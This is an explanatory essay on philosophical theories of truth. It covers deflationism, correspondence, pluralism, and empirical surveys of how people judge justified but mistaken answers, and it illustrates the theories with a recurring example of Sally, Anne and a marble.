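If Anne says that the marble is in the box, then the marble is in the box; if she says that the lid is open, then the lid is open; and so on.

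This list never ends, because there is no end to what Anne might say. We can't shorten it to "Whatever Anne says, it", because "it" takes the place of a noun, and the second half of each "if" needs a whole sentence. The equivalence schema solves the problem. It lets us replace "the marble is in the box" with "the proposition that the marble is in the box is true", which contains a noun phrase. Once we have done this for every item, "it" can take the place of all the noun phrases, and the list becomes:

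For every proposition, if Anne says it, it is true.

In ordinary English, we need the word "true" to make generalisations such as "Everything Anne says is true". Quine gave the example of "If time flies, then time flies", from which we generalise by saying that all sentences of the form "If p, then p" are true. We also need "true" when we don't know what someone said. Sally can believe that what Anne whispered is true without having heard it.

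This explains why Yudkowsky's solitary AI needed a notion of truth only for stating general lessons.

### From single instances to general laws

Horwich's list of instances has a weakness. Anyone who understands "true" and "if" can see that every proposition of the form "if p, then p" is true. From Horwich's instances, we can prove this for any single proposition we choose. For example, we know by logic that if the marble is in the box, then the marble is in the box, and the schema lets us conclude that this proposition is true.

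But we can't prove it for all propositions at once. A proof has a finite number of steps, so it can use only a finite number of instances, and the instances for a thousand propositions imply nothing about the next one. Tarski noticed that the instances alone don't imply such general laws, and Anil Gupta and others later turned this into an objection to minimalism.

Horwich replied that when we look at the proof for one proposition, we can see that a similar proof would work for any other, and that this justifies us in accepting the law. That does seem to be how people come to accept it, but it relies on a principle of reasoning that isn't among the instances. Field preferred to let people reason directly with the letter "p", without first putting a sentence in its place. Other deflationists replace the list with a single definition:

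x is true if and only if, for some p, x is the proposition that p, and p.

Sally's belief fails this test. She believes the proposition that the marble is in the basket, but the marble isn't there. The definition also gives us the general laws, because it applies to every x.

Critics reply that the definition would be circular, because we usually explain "for some p" in terms of truth. We say that "for some p, p" holds if at least one sentence that could replace "p" is true. Christopher Hill answered in 2002 by explaining "for some p" through rules of inference, such as the rule that lets us infer "for some p, p" from "the marble is in the box". Several philosophers doubt that this works when the letter stands for propositions, but a correspondence theorist who explains "or" by rules of inference can hardly object to the method in general.

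Another worry is that a theory of truth with the general laws may be too powerful to count as thin. Kurt Gödel proved that the standard axioms of arithmetic, if consistent, can't be used to prove their own consistency. But if we add suitable laws of truth, we can argue that all the axioms are true, that the rules of proof lead only from truths to truths, and that every theorem is therefore true. Since "0 = 1" isn't true, it isn't a theorem, so arithmetic is consistent. Stewart Shapiro asked in 1998 how thin truth can be if it lets us learn more about numbers.

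Field answered that we are still using "true" only to generalise here. We already accepted each axiom, and the word lets us state something about all of them that we couldn't state before. His reply is reasonable, because a more expressive language often lets us prove more. But it means deflationists should stop saying that truth adds nothing.

### Why true beliefs help people succeed

Sally and Anne both want the marble, but only Anne finds it. We can explain her success in two ways:

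- **With "true":** Anne believes that the marble is in the box. Her belief is true, so when she looks in the box, she finds it.
- **Without "true":** Anne believes that the marble is in the box. The marble is in the box, so when she looks there, she finds it.

The second explanation leaves nothing out. We can explain Sally's failure in the same way, by saying that she believes the marble is in the basket and it isn't.

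Hilary Putnam argued in 1978 that the general explanation is different. People tend to reach their goals if their beliefs are true, and many of their beliefs about how to do so are true, so they tend to reach many of their goals. This seems to be a law about the effects of truth, and it covers even beliefs nobody has ever had. Putnam concluded that there is more to truth than the logic of the word "true".

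Horwich and other deflationists reply that the supposed law sums up another endless list. If Anne believes that the marble is in the box, and it is in the box, she will find it. If Mary believes that the party is at 1001 Northside Avenue, and it is at 1001 Northside Avenue, she will get there. No item on the list contains the word "true". But we may still wonder why all the items hold. Here is one explanation:

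1. Someone does A because they believe that doing A will get them what they want.
2. Doing A will get them what they want.
3. So they get what they want.

Replacing line 2 with "Their belief is true" would make no difference, given the schema. The items on the list follow one pattern because of how beliefs and desires lead people to act, and we can describe that pattern without saying what truth consists in.

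Nic Damnjanovic objected in 2005 that we don't usually treat laws this way. If metals conduct electricity, then being a metal helps explain why a wire conducts, and nobody says that "metal" only sums up a list. A deflationist can reply that metals share a structure that explains why each of them conducts, whereas Anne's search succeeds because of where the marble is and Mary's journey succeeds because of where the party is. Some philosophers instead accept that truth explains success but deny that this makes it a substantive property.

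Philip Kitcher thinks the deflationists' list misses a more systematic explanation of success. Someone with a good map of a town reaches one place after another. We can explain each trip separately, but we would miss that they all succeed because the marks on the map match the layout of the town. If people find their way with something like a map in their heads, a similar match would explain why they succeed so often.

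This is the best evidence for correspondence that the argument from success provides, because the match between map and town is a real relation that explains why so many of the traveller's beliefs about the town are true. But it doesn't explain what it is for those beliefs to be true, so a deflationist can accept both the match and the explanation. Chase Wrenn, in a reply to Kitcher, even argued that deflationists are better placed than their opponents to explain systematic success.

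Will Gamester raised a further problem in 2018. Suppose the box tips over just as Sally reaches the basket, and the marble rolls to her feet. Sally and Anne both get what they wanted, but Sally does so by coincidence. It is natural to say that Anne succeeded because her belief was true, while Sally succeeded even though hers was false. The deflationist can say instead that Anne succeeded because she believed the marble was in the box and it was. To generalise this explanation, we need something like Ramsey's "for all p", or the word "true" in its place.

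It is also doubtful that truth is exactly the property that helps people. *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010) argues that some other properties of beliefs, which resemble truth, "screen off" truth from success. This means that once we know a belief has one of these properties, learning that it is also true tells us nothing more about whether it will help. Being close enough for the purpose might be such a property. If Sally believes the marble is 30 cm from the wall and it is actually 31 cm away, she will find it just as easily as if she had been exactly right. *Truths are valuable, truth isn't* traces the benefits to psychological regularities involving people's correct beliefs about the world, not to truth as such. If either is right, Putnam's law gives us little reason to look for the nature of truth.

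### Truth as a standard for belief

Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket is false but justified. If she states it, she isn't being careless, but she is still wrong. She fails to meet the standard stated in *The Price of Truth*, that a belief is correct if and only if its content is true.

Crispin Wright argued in 1992 that deflationists are committed to this standard by their own schema, and that it undermines their view. His argument compares truth with justification:

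1. If it isn't true that the marble is in the box, then the marble isn't in the box.
2. If the marble isn't in the box, then it is true that it isn't in the box.
3. So if it isn't true that the marble is in the box, it is true that it isn't.
4. But if someone has no justification for believing that the marble is in the box, it doesn't follow that they have justification for believing that it isn't.
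5. So truth and justification are different standards.

A stranger who has just walked into the room has no reason to believe either, which illustrates line 4. Wright concluded that "true" must stand for a substantial property because it sets a standard of its own.

Lines 1 to 5 seem right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Field and Horwich accept that truth and justification are different standards. On their view, the standard of truth is an endless list of rules, such as not to say that the marble is in the basket if it isn't, or that snow is green if it isn't. "True" has its usual use here, which is to let us state them all at once. Field adds that people can want to follow these rules and go around "badgering" others to want the same.

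Wright could still ask why we have these rules rather than others. Correspondence doesn't obviously answer this, because even if Sally's belief fails to stand in some relation to the marble, we can ask why she should want her beliefs to stand in that relation. One answer is that people with false beliefs look for things in the wrong places. Another is that truth matters for its own sake, but some philosophers, including Shamik Dasgupta, deny this. If they are right, we may have the standard only because it is useful to us, and then we don't need a special property to explain its authority.

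Wright's distinction does count against those who identify truth with justification. Ingthorsson points out that if "true" meant "justified", evidence that a belief is true would only be evidence that it is justified, and we could no longer say what the evidence was for.

### Truth and meaning

Many philosophers and linguists explain what a sentence means by giving its truth condition. The Irish sentence "Tá féar glas" is true if and only if grass is green, and on Davidson's theory this can tell us what the sentence means, provided we know that we derived the truth condition in the right way. But the explanation helps only someone who already understands "true". Deflationists use similar statements to explain "true" to people who already understand the sentences. Michael Dummett argued in 1959 that nobody can use the same statements to explain both meaning and truth. Horwich compares this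 to a single equation with two unknowns.

Horisk (2008), in *Truth, Meaning, and Circularity*, distinguishes two versions of the objection. One concerns the order in which people learn things:

1. We can learn what a sentence means by first learning its truth condition.
2. If deflationism is correct, we can learn a sentence's truth condition only by first learning what it means.
3. So we can learn what a sentence means only if we have already learned what it means.

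Horisk replies that neither side has to claim that we know a sentence's meaning or its truth condition first. Knowing that Alice and Mike are going to the party is enough for knowing that Alice is going, even though nobody could know the first without already knowing the second. Similarly, knowing a truth condition may be enough for knowing a meaning even if we learn both at once. Davidson imagined someone interpreting a completely unknown language. They guess what a sentence means, test the guess against what speakers say and do, and revise it. When the guess is good enough to count as knowledge, they simultaneously come to know what the sentence means and when it is true.

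The other version concerns explanation. Deflationists explain the concept of truth by using the concept of meaning, or that of a proposition, while Davidson explains meaning by using truth. Horisk accepts that combining these explanations is circular but thinks this is harmless. If we already have both concepts, we can learn how they are connected, just as someone who knows what squares and right angles are can learn that every square has four right angles. The circularity would be harmful only if we were trying to reduce one concept to the other.

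This lets us hold both views, but it weakens the slogan that the schema is all there is to say about truth. If truth helps us understand meaning, its connection with meaning seems to be something the schema leaves out. Michael Williams replied in 1999 that "true" only generalises in theories of meaning too, since each theorem about a particular sentence has the form of an instance of the schema. That is plausible for the theorems, but less so for the general claim that meaning consists in truth conditions.

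A deflationist can also explain meaning in other ways. Horwich explains it by how people use words, and Robert Brandom by which inferences they make with them. Field's account appeals to a sentence's role in thinking and to what it indicates about the world, as Anne's saying "The marble is in the box" indicates where the marble is. None of these accounts is generally accepted. Field's brings back connections between words and things much like those he wanted for his theory of truth in 1972, but he now needs them to explain what people mean, and uses the schema to explain truth. A correspondence theorist may feel that the relation to reality has only moved from the theory of truth to the theory of meaning.

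### Whether correspondence is a rival at all

David Lewis argued in 2001 that there is no distinct correspondence theory of truth to compete with deflationism. The theory says that truth is correspondence to fact. If facts are just true propositions, this adds nothing to the equivalence schema. If they are truthmakers, the theory becomes the claim that every truth has something whose existence implies it. By applying the schema, we can remove the word "true" from each instance:

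Cats purr if and only if there is something whose existence implies that cats purr.

Lewis said that this claim is about what the purring of cats depends on. There are similar claims about flying pigs and everything else, but none of them is about truth. He found such claims interesting and sympathised with them, but denied that they make up a theory of truth.

Marian David defended the correspondence theory in 2004. One way to answer Lewis is to apply his method to other theories. If truth is coherence, the schema lets us conclude that cats purr if and only if the proposition that cats purr coheres with the right system of beliefs. This conclusion doesn't contain the word "true" either, but the coherence theory is surely still a theory of truth. A theory can be about truth even if, together with the schema, it implies things that are not about truth.

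This answer works for a definition such as Russell's, on which a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact, but the truthmaker principle is still circular as a definition. Lewis's dilemma also remains a challenge to anyone who wants to treat facts as more than true propositions without defending truthmakers.

Critics have a different reason for thinking that deflationism leaves correspondence out. Nearly everyone agrees that what Anne believes is true *because* the marble is in the box. The objection goes:

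1. The proposition that the marble is in the box is true because the marble is in the box.
2. Necessarily, that proposition is true if and only if the marble is in the box.
3. So the marble is in the box because the marble is in the box.

Line 3 is false, since nothing explains itself in this way. If deflationists accept line 2, it seems they have to reject line 1.

The argument replaces one half of line 2 with the other in line 1, which states which half explains the other. That kind of replacement doesn't generally work in "because" statements. Someone is your first cousin because they are a child of your aunt or uncle, and the two necessarily go together, but nobody is your first cousin because they are your first cousin. Many correspondence theorists also accept line 2, so they need this reply as much as deflationists do.

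Horwich accepts that a proposition is true because something in the world is a certain way, and even that truths correspond to the facts in some sense. He denies only that this tells us what truth is. *Truthmakers, Deflationism and Weak Correspondence* develops Lewis's argument but reaches a more moderate conclusion, claiming that the schema is enough to establish a single property of truth and, with it, a weak but non-trivial correspondence theory. If correspondence means only that a thought is true when things are as it represents them, deflationists have no reason to reject it.

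When Frederick Stoutland asked in 1999 whether we need correspondence truth, he meant something stronger, a property that a truthbearer has because of its relation to what it is about, much as a man is a father because of his relation to a child. Deflationists can agree that all true sentences share a property in some sense, since any collection of sentences does, even the sentences people have uttered in Helsinki in December. But they deny that a relation to reality makes up the nature of truth.

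Stoutland also distinguished falsehood from error. The proposition that the marble is in the basket would be false even if nobody believed it, but there would be no mistake unless somebody did. We can use the schema to say when the proposition is false, but to say why Sally is mistaken, we also need to explain what it is to believe something and why beliefs can be correct or incorrect. Stoutland suspected that correspondence wouldn't help explain this, especially if it is a purely physical relation like the one Field wanted in 1972. A theory based on biological functions might do better, but it explains error by what beliefs are for rather than by a definition of truth.

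Ingthorsson distinguishes what truth is, how we use the word "true", and how we decide what to believe. On this view, correspondence is an account of what truth is, deflationists mostly explain how the word works, and coherence and usefulness are reasons for believing something. The theories therefore conflict only when someone denies that beliefs ever correspond to reality, as some idealists did, or insists that a theory of truth has to be a theory of the word. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) makes a related distinction for language models, between the reality that determines whether an output is correct and the ways of detecting and correcting errors, such as measurement or looking things up.

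Ingthorsson compares philosophers who study the word "true" to the opponents of Galileo, who argued that the sun couldn't have spots because "sun" meant a perfectly pure body. Galileo answered that things come first and names afterwards. People also use "true" loosely. If a boy says that a certain cereal is good and his brother says "That's true", the brother may mean only that he likes it too. This doesn't show that there is no such thing as truth, just as there is such a thing as dryness even though "dry" means one thing for weather and another for wine or humour.

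The comparison with Galileo works only if we can pick out correspondence without relying on the word "true", as we can point to the sun. Ingthorsson thinks we can. In his example, you imagine what is inside a wrapped present, then open it and find that you were right. You conclude that your belief already matched the present while it was still wrapped. But if you imagined a marble, a deflationist can describe the same experience by saying that you thought there was a marble in the present, and there was. Ingthorsson has to show that this description leaves out a relation between the belief and the marble, and that this relation is more than what it takes for the belief to be about a marble.

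## One kind of truth or several: pluralism and the survey evidence

Ingthorsson's wrapped present and Sally's marble are physical objects, and correspondence seems a natural account of true beliefs about such things. It seems less natural for the beliefs that Anne was wrong to move the marble, that seven is a prime number, or that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. A complete physical description of the room would include the marble and the box, but not that it was wrong to move the marble. Numbers have no location, and Holmes never existed. If these beliefs are still true, perhaps truth isn't always correspondence to reality.

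The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four replies that a correspondence theorist can give. Applied to morality, they are:

- Moral claims are neither true nor false. Someone who says that Anne was wrong to move the marble is expressing disapproval, and might as well have booed.
- Moral claims are all false, because nothing has the properties they ascribe.
- Moral truths correspond to facts of a less puzzling kind, such as facts about how people in a society behave.
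- There are moral facts, and moral truths correspond to them.

These replies suit some subjects better than others. Few people could believe that "Seven is prime" is false. If we accept facts about numbers, we avoid that result, but we have to say what those facts are. For fiction, it seems best to look for facts of another kind. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is plausibly short for a claim about what happens in Conan Doyle's stories, and there are ordinary facts about what the stories contain.

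The view that moral claims are neither true nor false has trouble with arguments like this one:

1. Anyone who moves another person's marble without asking does something wrong.
2. Anne moved Sally's marble without asking.
3. So Anne did something wrong.

This argument is clearly valid, and we usually explain validity by saying that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. We can't give that explanation here if lines 1 and 3 are incapable of being true. Many philosophers think such arguments refute the view, though its defenders can look for another account of validity.

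### Truth as a job that different properties can do

Pluralists about truth instead accept that there are moral and mathematical truths, but hold that these are true in a different way from truths about marbles, so no single theory has to cover everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) explains that each traditional theory looks plausible for some subjects and not for others. Correspondence seems right for claims about ladders and ladles, while coherence with a body of law seems right for the claim that manslaughter is a felony.

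In the 1992 book where he argued that truth and justification are different standards, Crispin Wright began with platitudes about truth, such as that to assert something is to present it as true, and that if a claim can be true, so can its negation. He held that any property that satisfies the basic platitudes, including the equivalence schema, deserves the name "truth". For some subjects, this property might be a kind of lasting justification, which a claim has if we have good reason to accept it and would still have good reason however much more we learned. That is more plausible for jokes than for the distant bucket of rocks. The bucket may hold nine rocks even if nobody could ever find out, but it is odd to suppose that a joke is funny if nobody, however well placed, could ever tell.

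In a 2009 book, Michael Lynch treated truth as a role that different properties can fill. We collect the most important platitudes about truth, replace "true" with a blank, and ask what property could fill the blank for a given subject. Correspondence might fill it for claims about marbles, and lasting justification for moral claims. On Lynch's view, to be true is to have *some* property that fills the role, so truth itself is neither correspondence nor lasting justification. Winning is similar, since a chess player wins by checkmate and a runner by crossing the line first, but both have won.

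Wright objected that we can't choose the platitudes without first deciding that they are true, which requires already knowing what truth is. Lynch answered that every attempt to define "true" by its role faces this difficulty, and perhaps every theory of truth does. This answer is reasonable if we want an account of the property rather than a way to teach someone the concept.

Pluralists also have to show that the properties they propose can serve as truth in their domains. Some suggest that mathematical truth is coherence with axioms. But Gödel showed that if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, there are sentences for which we could add either the sentence or its negation to the axioms without contradiction. If coherence means only consistency, such a sentence and its negation both cohere with the axioms, but they can't both be true. A pluralist therefore needs a stricter notion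 of coherence, or has to accept that some arithmetical sentences are neither true nor false.

### Arguments and sentences that mix subjects

Suppose that line 2 of the argument about Anne is true by correspondence, and lines 1 and 3 by lasting justification. A valid argument should never lead from truths to something untrue, but these three lines are not all true in the same way. J. C. Beall proposed in 2000 that an argument is valid if the conclusion is true in some way whenever every premise is true in some way. Christine Tappolet replied that being true in some way is then a property that all truths share, so there is one kind of truth after all.

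A pluralist can deny that this is a genuine property. Things that are marbles, moons or hats needn't have anything in common, and perhaps the same goes for claims that correspond or have lasting justification. But then it is hard to see why preserving such a miscellaneous property makes an argument good. It seems better to accept the shared property and say that it depends on the more specific ones. Lynch can do this easily, since on his view every truth has a property that plays the role of truth.

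"And" raises a similar question. In what way is it true that the marble is in the box and Anne was wrong to put it there? One proposal is to rank the ways of being true. Suppose that correspondence counts as 2, lasting justification as 1 and falsehood as 0. An "and" sentence gets the lower of its parts' values and an "or" sentence the higher:

- "The marble is in the box *and* Anne was wrong to put it there" gets 1.
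- "The marble is in the box *or* Anne was wrong to put it there" gets 2.

This gives every such sentence a value, but it makes the "and" sentence true in the moral way only, although its truth depends just as much on where the marble is. "Not" is a bigger problem, because we can't work out the value of a negation from the value of the original sentence. If "The marble is in the basket" gets 0, its negation should get 2, because it is a truth about a marble. But if "Anne was right to move the marble" gets 0, its negation should get only 1.

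Douglas Edwards suggested in 2008 that an "and" sentence is true in its own way, distinct from the ways its halves are true, because each half is true in some way. Aaron Cotnoir objected that this says very little about what that distinct way is. Lynch's rule is that an "and" sentence is true when each half has the property that plays the role of truth for it. This is sensible, but it is just the usual rule for "and" with Lynch's account of "true" substituted in.

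So pluralists seem to need a general notion of truth for reasoning, and deflationists think the equivalence schema already provides one, since it applies to every subject. Mark Sainsbury, following Quine, argued that we can explain the differences between subjects without supposing that there are several kinds of truth. Trees, cruelty and humour are different things, which is enough to explain why finding out about oaks is unlike finding out who is funnier. Similarly, footballers can score from a corner or off an opponent's foot, but nobody concludes that there are several kinds of goal. According to the encyclopedia, pluralists have yet to answer this objection adequately. They could say that we could know any truth about jokes, while some truths about buckets could be beyond what we could know. But that may also be a difference between jokes and buckets, rather than between kinds of truth.

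### Whether correspondence is one relation

Some philosophers keep correspondence for every subject but allow it to take different forms. Gila Sher holds that physical claims correspond to the physical structure of the world, logical truths to its formal structure, and moral claims perhaps to psychological or social structure. For Sher, the truth of "Causing pain is bad" depends on how "causing", "pain" and "bad" each relate to the world. The sentence is harder to handle for a pluralist who has to assign it to a single subject. Sher accepts that her own view is a kind of pluralism.

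Terence Horgan and several colleagues instead claim that correspondence is a single relation that can be direct or indirect. A claim corresponds directly when its words refer to things in the world that have the properties and relations it ascribes to them. Most claims correspond indirectly. For example, the claim that an online university is a university can be true even if a strict inventory of the world would include no universities, because the claim meets the standards for using the word, given what people and computers are doing.

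Ulatowski argues that correspondence is not one relation on either sort of theory. Russell understood it as shared structure, Austin as correlation by convention, and possibly Tarski as reference and satisfaction. Ulatowski thinks the later versions add to Russell's without replacing it, so together they can cover numbers and fictional characters. But Austin denied that a true statement has to share the structure of a fact. These look more like rival accounts of one relation than accounts of several, just as rival theories of gravity don't show that there are several kinds of gravity.

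Ulatowski's argument against Horgan is better. A father and his five-year-old son both say that Santa Claus has a white beard. The son thinks there is a real man with a beard, so he means the claim to correspond directly. The father knows there isn't, but accepts the claim by the standards of the story. Ulatowski argues that Horgan's theory has no rule for deciding which kind of correspondence applies to their conversation. Horgan also has to explain why it is true that Krampus is a demon who devours children but false that Santa Claus is one. Ulatowski recommends treating Christmas stories as a subject with its own kind of truth.

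We could also say that father and son are making different claims. The father's is about what happens in the story, and it is true. The son's is about an actual man, and it is false or has no content, because there is no such man. Both claims then depend on reality for their truth in the same way, and only their truth conditions differ. Ulatowski concedes that different standards might reflect a single underlying relation.

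### What philosophers and other people say

Pluralists who rely on platitudes need to know what people ordinarily believe about truth. So do many correspondence theorists, because their main positive argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that their view is obvious. Descartes wrote that nobody can be ignorant of what truth is, and that the word denotes the conformity of thought with its object. The Oxford English Dictionary defines truth as "Conformity with fact; agreement with reality". Critics reply that "corresponds to the facts" is an everyday way of saying "is true", and that using it doesn't commit anyone to a theory.

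The 2009 PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers in 99 leading departments which theory of truth they favoured. Of those who answered, 50.8% accepted or leaned towards correspondence, 24.8% a deflationary theory and 6.9% an epistemic theory, which explains truth through justification or knowledge. The other 17.5% gave some other answer. In the 2020 survey, about half also favoured correspondence. It is the most popular view, but if it were obviously true, we would expect more philosophers to accept it.

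Researchers have been asking people without philosophical training about truth since the 1930s, when the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss interviewed about 300 of them. Reuter and Brun (2021), in *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth*, report that he asked questions such as what all true things have in common. The answers varied so much that Næss concluded there are several common-sense notions of truth, none of them dominant. But most people can use words they can't define. Someone thinking of arithmetic may also answer differently from someone thinking of the weather, and Næss did not control for this.

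Robert Barnard and Ulatowski did so in 2013. Some participants read that Anna had worked out that 30 + 55 = 85, and others that Bruno had painted his house the colour of a clear summer sky and claimed it was blue. Everyone then rated the statement "If a claim reports how the world is, then it is true" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.63 after the story about the house and 2.81 after the one about the sum. The difference fits the pluralists' idea that correspondence suits some subjects better than others. But it may show only that people hesitate to describe a sum as a report about the world.

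### Justified answers that don't fit the facts

Reuter and Brun asked people about particular cases. In one story, Robert says that Jill is at a party because she told him she would go, but she has changed her plans and isn't there. In another, Maria says that she has a certain Rolex watch in her safe, but a burglar has taken it. Both answers are justified, like Sally's belief, but wrong. Yet of the 91 people whose answers counted, 59.6% of those who read about the party called Robert's answer true, and 56.8% of those who read about the watch called Maria's true. Neither result differed significantly from an even split.

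Another 100 people were still divided when the question spelled out what Robert or Maria had said. For the party, 23 said "true" and 24 said "false". For the watch, 32 said "true" and 16 said "false". The rest were unsure.

Reuter and Brun then reversed the stories for 94 people. Robert forgets that Jill said she wouldn't go to the party and says that she is there, which she is. This time 65.2% called his answer true, as a correspondence theorist would. But when Maria forgets that she owns the watch and says it isn't in her safe, and a burglar has taken it, only 35.4% called her answer true.

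People who call Maria's justified mistake true may mean that she was honest. To test this, Reuter and Brun gave the original watch story to 137 more people in three groups. The first group only had to say whether her answer was true or false, and 71.1% said "true". The second group first had to say whether she had answered to the best of her knowledge. They all said yes, and 51.1% then called her answer true. In the third group, 44.7% agreed that her answer was "correct". So a concern with honesty may explain some of the answers but probably not all. Reuter and Brun conclude that "true" is ambiguous and can mean either that a statement fits reality or that it fits the speaker's other beliefs.

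These experiments left open whether the same person uses "true" in both ways. In Reuter's *The Ambiguity of 'True' in English, German, and Chinese*, the same people judged two mistaken answers. In one, Maria says that Tom is at a party, because he told her he would be. In the other, Jennifer gives the wrong chemical formula for sugar, which she learned from her father.

| Language | Called Maria's answer true | Called Jennifer's answer true | Called only Maria's true |
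|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47% | 13% | 29 of 79 people |
| German | 51% | 13% | 34 of 80 people |
| Mandarin | 72% | 30% | 37 of 79 people |

In each language, over a third of the participants treated the two mistakes differently. (The Mandarin speakers all lived outside China.) This difference is a problem for both correspondence and the usual kind of pluralism, because parties and sugar are both parts of the physical world. Reuter suggests that people may care more about the facts when more is at stake, or may think that Tom is a better authority on his plans than Jennifer's father is on chemistry. In English, more people also called Maria's answer true if they read about her first.

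The wording of the question also seems to matter. In *Truth and perspective*, Ricciardi and Reuter (2025) found that people typically judge by the facts when asked about a proposition, but that many adopt the speaker's point of view when asked about the speaker's answer. This suggests that people disagree partly about what they are evaluating. "Maria's answer" can mean what she said or her act of saying it, and the act may be blameless even if what she said is false.

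### Maps of the word "truth"

In *Tracing Truth Through Conceptual Scaling*, Huber, Künstle and Reuter asked 149 people to list three features of "truth", "true" or "falsehood". For "truth" and "true", about 70% mentioned honesty and only about 40% mentioned facts, reality or something similar.

A further 194 people compared words three at a time, saying, for example, whether "truth" was more like "fact" or "honesty". A computer used these answers to draw a map for each person, with similar words close together. Huber and colleagues compared these maps with those of three imaginary people, one who saw truth as mainly a matter of facts, one of reasons and one of honesty. The typical distance between the real and imaginary maps was smallest for facts (0.50), followed by honesty (0.58) and reasons (0.62).

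Reason's *The Surprising Divide Over What Counts as True* (2026) describes a study in the journal *Cognition* that appears to be the published version of this work. The study classed 55% of 200 participants as closest to correspondence. Of the 128 who judged the story about Maria and Tom three months later, 68 called her answer false and 60 called it true. Their maps predicted their answers only modestly. The maps used just two words for each view. The words for coherence were "justification" and "reason", which people can associate with truth without thinking that truth is coherence.

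### What surveys can show about truth

Wyatt and Ulatowski, in *Looking across languages*, argue that ordinary beliefs about truth are preliminary evidence of what truth is. People often succeed when they rely on these beliefs, for example to decide which sources to trust, and this is some reason to think the beliefs are right. Philosophical arguments or scientific discoveries could still outweigh this evidence. Since truth presumably doesn't differ between language communities, Wyatt and Ulatowski want researchers to study many languages, not just English.

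Wyatt and Ulatowski also think surveys bear on Russell's objection to the coherence theory. Russell noted that a coherent story could include the hanging of Bishop Stubbs for murder, although this never happened. Wyatt and Ulatowski say we need to find out whether most competent speakers would say it is false that he was hanged for murder. But Russell's objection needs only the equivalence schema and the fact that the bishop was not hanged, which we can learn from historical records without a survey.

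In an article on Næss's data, Asay distinguishes truth itself from the concept of truth, the word "true" and people's conceptions of truth. Interviews are evidence about people's conceptions, which may be mistaken, as people's conceptions of simultaneity were. In *Intuitive Theories of Truth*, Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues (2026) likewise separate how people judge truth from how they ought to define it. They add that deciding whether a statement is true is different from deciding whether to call it true. In one earlier experiment, people knew exactly how accurate a statement was, but their verdicts still varied with whether its source was trying to inform or to deceive, perhaps because they did not want to endorse a deceiver.

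Surveys count against the claim that everyone who understands "true" uses it for correspondence. But the people who called Maria's answer true had just read that Tom was not at the party, and nothing suggests that they thought he was. They could distinguish whether Maria had good reason for her answer from whether Tom was there. Reuter and Brun rely on the same distinction when they recommend avoiding "true" and saying instead that Maria's answer was coherent with what she knew, but that the watch was not in fact in her safe. If half of all English speakers used "true" to mean "reasonable", we would need another word for the difference between Anne's correct belief about the marble and Sally's mistaken one, but we would still have to explain that difference.

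We can't tell from the surveys whether correspondence explains that difference. Researchers count the answer "false" as support for correspondence, but a deflationist would give the same answer. By the equivalence schema, the proposition that Tom is at the party is true only if he is there, and he isn't.
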